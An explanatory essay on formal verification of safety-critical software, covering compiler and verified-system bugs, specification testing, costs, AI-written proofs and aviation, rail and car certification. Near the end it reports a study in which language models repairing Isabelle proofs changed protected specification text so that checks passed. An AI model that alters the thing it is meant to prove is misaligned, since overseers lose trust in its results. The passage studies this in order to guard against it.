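A model can also leave out a variable. According to Lufthansa's manual, crews could add up to 20 knots in wind shear, and excessive speed could lengthen the landing roll by about 25%. But the manual's distance tables gave no method for calculating this effect, although they had corrections for less important factors such as ice on the aircraft, and they had no figures for tailwinds above 10 knots. The aircraft's ground speed was 154 knots when both sides of the landing gear had touched down, compared with a normal landing speed of 130. Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so the extra speed alone added about 40%.

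The runway was also slippery. The aircraft's deceleration fell from about 2.6 m/s² to 1.4 m/s² near the end, as worn tyres slid on the water. But its average deceleration was higher than the manual's figure for a runway under 6 millimetres of water, which was calculated without reverse thrust. The Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw therefore attributed the difference from a normal landing to the high speed and the late touchdown.

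### Compilers and the machines they assume

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested C compilers with Csmith, a program they built to write random C programs. Csmith avoids operations whose meaning C leaves open, so each of its programs has only one correct result. The team compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared their outputs. If one output differed from the others, the compiler behind it was probably wrong. The team never saw two unrelated compilers make the same mistake.

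"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" describes three years of testing that led to more than 325 bug reports to the developers of 11 compilers. Every compiler tested, including some that engineers routinely use for safety-critical systems, crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. Turning off optimisation, a common precaution, didn't remove all the bugs.

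CompCert, the compiler with a correctness proof, did much better. The team found six bugs that produced wrong code in its front end, which the proof did not yet cover. One affected the expression `-1 <= (1 && x)`. The part in brackets is always 0 or 1, so the comparison is always true, but the compiled code returned false. The main developer then extended the proof to more of the front end. After about six processor-years of testing, the development version was the only compiler in which Csmith could find no wrong-code errors. This is strong evidence that the proof works, because all the other compilers had bugs in their optimisers, which CompCert's proof covers.

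Two further bugs came from a false assumption about the hardware. One type of PowerPC instruction stores a memory offset in 16 bits, which can hold numbers from −32,768 to 32,767. CompCert's mathematical description of the processor left out this limit, and the compiler produced an offset of −44,432. The proof was correct, but only for a processor without the limit. The error did no harm because the assembler, which turns the instructions into binary code, rejected the number.

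A false assumption about timing would be just as dangerous for the cart. Suppose it starts to accelerate with 11.414 metres left, as the rule for a delay of 0.1 seconds allows, but the next command arrives after 0.5 seconds because the processor is busy. By then the cart is moving at 11 m/s with about 6 metres left. Even with full braking on dry ground, it hits the obstacle at about 7.7 m/s.

### Bugs at the edge of the proof

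For *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three research systems with machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each system keeps copies of the same data on several servers, which must agree even when messages get lost or machines crash. The team found 16 bugs, none of them in the protocols that the proofs covered. Eleven were in the shim layer, the unproved code that connects the proved program to the network and the disk. Three were in the verification tools and two in the specifications.

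Many of the shim bugs came from simple misunderstandings. Verdi's server was written as if one call to the operating system would return a client's whole request, but the network can deliver a request in pieces, and the server crashed when that happened. Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but its servers used a protocol that can lose or duplicate messages. Nine of the eleven shim bugs made servers crash or hang. A driver that passes on sensor readings could fail in the same ways.

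One of Verdi's crashes began in code generated from the proved program. A function called itself once for each entry in a list, and each call used some memory. When another server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind, the memory ran out. The proof did not cover how much memory the program needs.

The bugs in the tools were more alarming, because they could make a false proof look valid. IronFleet's build program read the verifier's first message, which reported no errors, and ignored the next one, which reported that the prover had crashed. After a crash, it therefore accepted any program, even an incorrect one. Such crashes could easily happen because the IronFleet package combined a 64-bit prover with 32-bit libraries.

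Translators are another weak point. In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026) mention an independent analysis of Hax, a tool that translates Rust programs into a form suitable for proofs. The analysis found that Hax slightly changed the meaning of some kinds of Rust code. They therefore use Hax in their own proofs only on simple functions that it translates reliably.

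Proof may still be useful. Fonseca and colleagues found no protocol bugs in the verified systems, while users and developers of four ordinary distributed systems reported 12 in one year. They warn against comparing the totals directly, because the ordinary systems were much larger and had far more users. Jones (2017), in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a message to a system-safety mailing list, objects that the fair comparison is with software built with the same resources using other techniques, which can't be made from the study's data.

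### Testing a specification

A specification holds vacuously when it is true only because the situation it covers never arises. For example, G(*request* → F *grant*) holds vacuously in any system where nobody ever makes a request. A tool can detect this by replacing F *grant* with "false" and checking again. If the formula still holds, no request ever occurs in the model, so the first check did not test whether requests are granted.

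Researchers at IBM reported in 1997 that about 20% of specifications typically passed vacuously when engineers first verified a new hardware design, and that these passes always pointed to a real problem. Vacuity checking is now a standard step in commercial model checkers, according to *Bounded Loops* (2026). But Ben-David, Copty and colleagues note in *Vacuity in practice* that engineers don't regard every vacuous pass as a problem, and that some forms of the check take a long time. The check also wouldn't have helped in Warsaw, because the A320's rule applied at every landing.

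*IronSpec* (Goldweber, Yu and colleagues) looks for specifications that are too weak. Its simplest example is a sorting program whose specification requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. IronSpec warns the engineer when a specification doesn't relate the output to the input. It also makes a specification slightly stricter and reruns the existing proof. If the cart's specification requires braking at 12 metres, the tool might try 13. If the proof still succeeds, the controller does more than the specification requires, and the engineer has to decide whether to adopt the stricter version.

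The tool helped find ten specification bugs across six real verified systems. Careful reading often misses such bugs. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) audited CLEVER, the set of Lean problems from the previous section, and found arguable errors in 80 of the 161 reference specifications that the benchmark's creators had accepted.

Fonseca and colleagues deliberately changed seven lines of IronFleet so that it no longer ignored repeated requests, and the proof still passed. For a cart, obeying the same "move forward one metre" request twice could be a serious error. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about this and didn't count it as a bug, because their definition of correctness did not require the system to ignore repeated requests.

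Engineers can also simulate a specification by running it on many examples. In *Proofs and Intuitions*, Feng and Sergey (2026) tested specifications of small programs on generated inputs and found that 10% of the specifications in leading benchmarks were too weak. Simulating the A320's rule would have revealed the delay only if the examples had included a banked landing with a strong tailwind.

### Testing and monitoring the assumptions

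Fonseca and colleagues also built a toolkit that tests the assumptions behind a proof. It duplicates and reorders network messages, interrupts writes to the disk, and gives the verifier programs that it ought to reject. The toolkit detects 13 of the 16 bugs, but it would probably do less well on a new system, because the team designed it after finding those bugs.

For a physical model, the equivalent is to measure the cart's braking on wet, icy and worn surfaces and compare the results with *B*. A thousand stops on a dry track would provide almost no evidence about braking on a wet one.

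Some assumptions can fail long after the tests, so a machine also needs to check them while it runs, as ModelPlex's monitors did successfully on VeriPhy's robot. But a warning has to come early enough. A monitor on the cart could detect within a fraction of a second that the brakes were delivering only half of *B*, and the cart would still hit an obstacle 10 metres away. Someone also has to act on the warning. The A320's display showed that the tailwind was above the limit, but the investigators found no sign that the crew reacted.

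### Looking for dangerous interactions

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed, starts from the harm that people want to avoid. Analysts draw the system as a set of controllers, including its human operators, with the commands and feedback that pass between them. They then ask of each command whether it would be dangerous

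- to give it,
- not to give it,
- to give it too early, too late or in the wrong order, or
- to stop it too soon or continue it too long.

Finally, they look for ways in which each dangerous case could arise, even if no component breaks.

Extending the A320's spoilers in flight is dangerous, and the braking rule was there to prevent it. Extending them late after touchdown is also dangerous. An analyst who asked how late extension could happen might notice that the rule requires weight on both sides of the aircraft, while pilots landing in a crosswind often put one side down first. This is easy to see after the accident, but an analyst might not have seen it beforehand.

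Most of the evidence for STPA comes from case studies in which it revealed problems that other methods had missed. These studies show that STPA is useful, but nobody knows how many problems the analysts missed. The results depend on who does the analysis and how well they understand the machine. Still, STPA is the only one of these methods designed to find requirements that nobody has written down.

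### How complete, and how faithful?

Goldweber and colleagues point out that nobody can prove a specification correct, because it expresses what people intend, so engineers have to judge it indirectly. *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* describes the usual approach of changing parts of the formulas and seeing whether the result changes. This can show that a formula has no effect, but not that a formula is missing. For a physical model, engineers can report how closely it matched recorded runs, but a close match is little evidence of how accurate the model is in conditions the recordings don't contain.

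There is not yet an accepted way to measure how complete a specification is or how faithful a model is. The designers of a delivery drone could test both for years without finding a mistake and still be unable to estimate reliably how much they might have missed.

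## What does this cost, and do certifiers accept it?

A company that wants to prove its drone safe must pay for the proofs, and a regulator must accept them as evidence. For decades, cost alone ruled out such proofs for most machines.

The seL4 kernel has about 10,000 lines of C, and its correctness proof has about 480,000 lines, or 48 per line of code. According to Fisher and colleagues, the team spent two person-years designing and writing the kernel, 11 proving it correct and another nine improving the proof tools. CompCert took three person-years, for 42,000 lines of program and proof together. Fisher and colleagues suggest two reasons why it took less work. A compiler's correct behavior is easy to state, while a kernel's specification is long. CompCert also works in more than ten passes, each with its own proof, whereas the parts of a small kernel depend heavily on each other.

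Reported effort varies with what people count. The survey *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* (Huang, Ebersold and colleagues, 2023, revised January 2026) lists 31.2 person-years for seL4 and 6 for CompCert. Its highest figure is 250, for the software that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain. Analysts checked about 150,000 lines of that software after other engineers had written them, which is usually harder than developing a program and its proof together.

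### What AI has done to the price

*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level to verify the xv6* (2026) describes how two researchers used AI agents to verify the kernel of xv6, a small operating system that universities use for teaching, in 102 days. The AI subscriptions cost less than $3,000, and the researchers also rented some computers. Most of their instructions were short, such as to finish a particular proof. They wrote long ones to settle which abstractions the agents should use.

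The $3,000 excludes the researchers' own time. If both had worked on nothing else, they would have spent a little over half a person-year, which would cost far more than the subscriptions. That effort is still far below seL4's 11 person-years, but the two kernels and their theorems differ too much for the ratio to measure how much work was saved.

Other researchers have tested how many of seL4's existing theorems a program can prove by itself. An earlier study with GPT-4 reached 27% on a sample of 340. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) reports 51.67% with a model small enough to run on a company's own computers, and *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* reports up to 77.6%. The three studies used different selections of theorems. In all of them, people had already written the theorem statements, which is a large part of the work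 in a new project.

*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes how one person working with AI agents built a stack, from an application down to a chip design, in five weeks, with each layer verified to a stated degree. That person had spent years building proof systems, so an ordinary engineer would probably need longer. The paper adds that although AI has reduced the work of producing proofs, it has not by itself made them easier to trust.

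### The tenfold saving at DornerWorks

The claim that INSPECTA's tools cut development time by a factor of ten comes from a single line in slides by Hatcliff and colleagues, who develop some of those tools. The slides attribute the finding to DornerWorks but give no baseline. Collins Aerospace (2024) lists DornerWorks as a member of the project team, so it isn't an independent customer.

VanVossen (2025), the engineer who did the work, presented *Rust-based Drivers & Verified Rust Applications on seL4* at the same conference. He reports spending 94 hours verifying the firewalls, six of them with an expert. He had no earlier experience with formal methods, but Kansas State University had given him a first version of the contracts. He then spent 12 hours setting up tests that HAMR generated from the same contracts. He says the tools "can improve development time" but doesn't mention a factor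 of ten.

His unit tests had already covered about 95% of the code, and verification found one new bug, an overflow that could occur because nothing limited the reported size of a packet. Ninety-four hours is a lot for one bug, though the proof also rules out every other violation of the contracts. The hours are good evidence that a newcomer can do this work with help. To establish a tenfold saving, someone would have to build comparable components with and without the tools and record the time for both.

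### Paris Metro Line 14

Railways have used proof for much longer. In the late 1980s RATP, which runs the Paris Metro, introduced software that controls train speed on a busy suburban line. Bonvoisin (2016), in *25 Years of Formal Methods at RATP*, says track trials revealed unsafe behaviour after the normal validation had ended. Experts then worked through proofs by hand and found safety bugs that the tests had missed. RATP later paid for an industrial version of the tools for the B method, and required its supplier to use the method on Line 14, the city's first driverless metro line.

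In the B method, engineers start with an abstract description of the program and an invariant. For the cart, the description might require only that each command leave enough room to stop. The engineers then refine the description in stages until it is detailed enough to translate into ordinary code. At each stage, a tool generates proof obligations, small theorems that together establish that every operation preserves the invariant and that the new version does only what the previous one allowed.

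Line 14's safety software had 86,000 lines of Ada, with 27,800 proof obligations. According to *Formal methods scalability, some real-world figures*, a message to a system-safety mailing list, people had to guide the proofs of 8.1% of these obligations (about 2,250), and the tool proved the rest automatically. The guided proofs took 7.1 person-months, or about 15 proofs per person per working day. That doesn't include writing the models, and the proofs covered only the properties that mattered for safety.

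The line opened in October 1998, and Bonvoisin wrote in 2016 that its software had never needed a modification. The proofs don't deserve all the credit for this impressive record, because the computers also used coded arithmetic to detect hardware errors and the trains ran on a closed track. The record has since ended. Siemens Mobility's *Metro line 14 in Paris* says Siemens replaced the old automation system, and that the new one began carrying passengers on 26 February 2024. CLEARSY's *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* (2024), from the company that sells the B tools, still says the software first developed with B continues to protect the line.

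RATP's later projects provide better evidence for proof. European procurement rules prevented RATP from insisting on B, so it developed PERF, a method that translates a supplier's finished code into a formal model and tries to prove that it meets safety requirements. Bonvoisin reports that every use of PERF revealed unsafe bugs that the supplier's validation had missed. Both methods checked the same software, although the comparison comes from RATP, which developed PERF.

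### What aviation certifiers ask for

Aviation authorities in the United States and Europe accept DO-178C, a 2011 standard, for showing that aircraft software is fit for use. It sorts software by how much harm a failure could do, from Level A, where it could cause a fatal crash, to Level E, where it would not affect safety. Level A has 71 objectives. Engineers must trace every requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and explain any code that no requirement calls for.

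They also have to measure how thoroughly the tests exercise the code. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) notes that the FAA requires critical aerospace software to have MC/DC coverage, short for modified condition/decision coverage. This means that for each condition in a decision, the tests must show that changing it alone can change the result. The cart's latch, `brake = !ok || (last && !stopped)`, has three conditions, and four tests are enough:

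| `ok` | `last` | `stopped` | `brake` |
|---|---|---|---|
| false | false | false | true |
| true | false | false | false |
| true | true | false | true |
| true | true | true | false |

Each row differs from the one above in a single condition, and the result changes every time. But all four tests would still pass if another part of the program calculated `ok` from the wrong braking rate.

DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, allows proofs to replace some of this evidence. The engineers must justify that the proof method is sound and defend every assumption. For the cart's software, the division would be roughly as follows:

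| Usual evidence | Can a proof replace it? |
|---|---|
| Reviews of whether the detailed design meets the requirements | Yes |
| Tests of whether a function gives the right results | Largely, if the proof also holds for the compiled code |
| Measurements of test coverage | Yes, for code verified by proof, with other checks for missing requirements and unneeded code |
| Tests on the real computer with its sensors and motors | No |
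| Judgements about whether the requirements are the right ones | No |

The condition about compiled code matters because tests also exercise the compiler. A company that drops the tests needs another reason to trust the compiler, such as CompCert's theorem.

Another supplement, DO-331, covers code generated from models. It requires engineers to check the model against requirements that exist outside it. Otherwise, they could show only that the code matches the model, which might itself be wrong.

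Tools need their own evidence, called tool qualification, when engineers rely on their output without checking it. For Level A software, a code generator such as KCG must meet the strictest of five qualification levels because it could put an error into the aircraft. A proof checker could only miss an error, so it falls under one of the two least strict levels. In principle, a language model that writes proofs may not need qualification if a qualified checker checks everything it produces.

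### Cars

The main automotive standard, ISO 26262, grades risks from A to D, with D the most serious. It recommends formal verification of software for grades C and D but lets manufacturers choose other methods. Manufacturers also have to assess whether a faulty tool could introduce or miss an error, and how likely they would be to notice. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own cars, so no authority approves a car's software before sale as the FAA does for an aircraft's. The European railway standard EN 50128 is more favourable to formal methods. Bonvoisin says it highly recommends them for the most critical software, while still permitting an approach based entirely on tests.

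### What an update changes

Certification covers a particular version of the software. After an update, engineers have to work out what the change could affect and produce new evidence for those parts. Contracts can make this much easier. If a supplier updates the cart's sensor and the new version still meets the sensor's contract, engineers need new evidence for the sensor, but the proofs of the controller and the whole cart still apply.

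An update can also affect other components in ways that no contract covers. For example, the new sensor program might use more processor time and delay the controller. This is one reason certifiers want engineers to analyse how a change affects the whole machine and to repeat some tests on the real hardware.

Proving a system again after a change usually takes much less work than proving it the first time. The seL4 team added a large new feature for less than 10% of the original effort. For iFACTS, a British air traffic control system, the first run of the proof tool took three hours, but rechecking a small change took seconds. Bonvoisin says PERF costs about as much as conventional methods at first and much less after changes. He also says that replacing validation tests with such proofs cut RATP's validation work by about 25%. These savings depend on keeping the tools and the people who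 understand the proofs, and many of the projects in the survey stopped maintaining their proofs.

### Certified parts and an uncertified whole

The FAA approves aircraft, engines and propellers, and generally considers software only as part of one of these. In 2004 it published guidance that lets a supplier reuse accepted evidence for a software component in another aircraft. The company that installs the component must still show that it suits the new system. ISO 26262 similarly lets a supplier develop a part under assumed conditions, and the car maker then checks that they hold. Both resemble assume-guarantee contracts, but people usually write the assumptions in ordinary language, so a tool like AGREE can't check them.

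RATP has met the same problem with a train-control system that lets equipment from one supplier replace equivalent equipment from another. Bonvoisin says this flexibility, along with questions of who owns the designs, makes it very difficult to ensure that the safety argument is complete. In 2016 RATP began using Event-B, a method related to B but meant for whole systems, to derive what each part must do. Its engineers' medium-term aim was a single proof from the hazards on the railway down to the code. Bonvoisin wrote that safety-critical software was almost mastered but whole systems were not.

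### Who is adopting it

The survey by Huang and colleagues covers 32 verified systems that people have used. Only seven are in aviation, transport or nuclear power, while 19 are compilers, libraries or operating systems. They say the main obstacle is that each project needs at least one verification expert. They also warn that teams mostly publish their successes. They finished selecting systems in October 2021, so the survey provides little evidence on whether AI is removing that obstacle.

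The US military is testing whether proof tools work on vehicles it already has. In June 2025 the Air Force announced a two-year project on the MQ-9 Reaper drone. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Air Force Reaper Drones to Test New Anti-Hacking Software*, the tools will analyse older versions of the drone's software, from the user interface to the flight-control commands, to demonstrate that they find flaws better than conventional testing. Using old versions should allow a fair comparison, because testers have already examined them. But finding more bugs would not prove that the drone flies safely. The project is the first of four demonstrations; the others involve the Army, the Navy, and a team from NASA and the Space Force.

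AdaCore, a commercial supplier whose proof tools are already used in avionics and rail, is working with the researchers behind Verus to make proved Rust practical for certified systems (Barker, 2026, *AdaCore and CMU Researchers Announce Collaboration around Formal Verification of Rust*). In September 2026, the seL4 Summit held a panel with speakers from Collins, Thales and Proofcraft on whether certification helps or hinders innovation, and which barriers could realistically be changed.

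### Rules for proofs that an AI wrote

A checker confirms that a proof is valid, but a certifier also needs to know that the AI proved the intended theorem. In *CAPRI*, Woodcock, Leite and colleagues (2026) had language models repair broken proofs in the proof assistant Isabelle and marked text the models were not allowed to change. Isabelle accepted 144 of the repairs, but in six of them the model had altered protected text. All six came from setups in which the model could edit the whole file and try repeatedly. When it could edit only the body of the proof, it made no forbidden changes and repaired 29 of 36 proofs, compared with 31 in the matching setup without the restriction.

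A rule for certifying such proofs could therefore require that the AI cannot edit the specification or the assumptions, that a separate program verifies this, and that the manufacturer keeps everything needed to run the check again. A rule for components would have to state when a proof that combines their contracts counts as evidence about the whole vehicle, and who must show that the contracts omit nothing important. Regulators have not yet agreed on either rule, so a drone maker with a valid proof for every component would still have to negotiate with them over how much of the usual evidence those proofs could replace.
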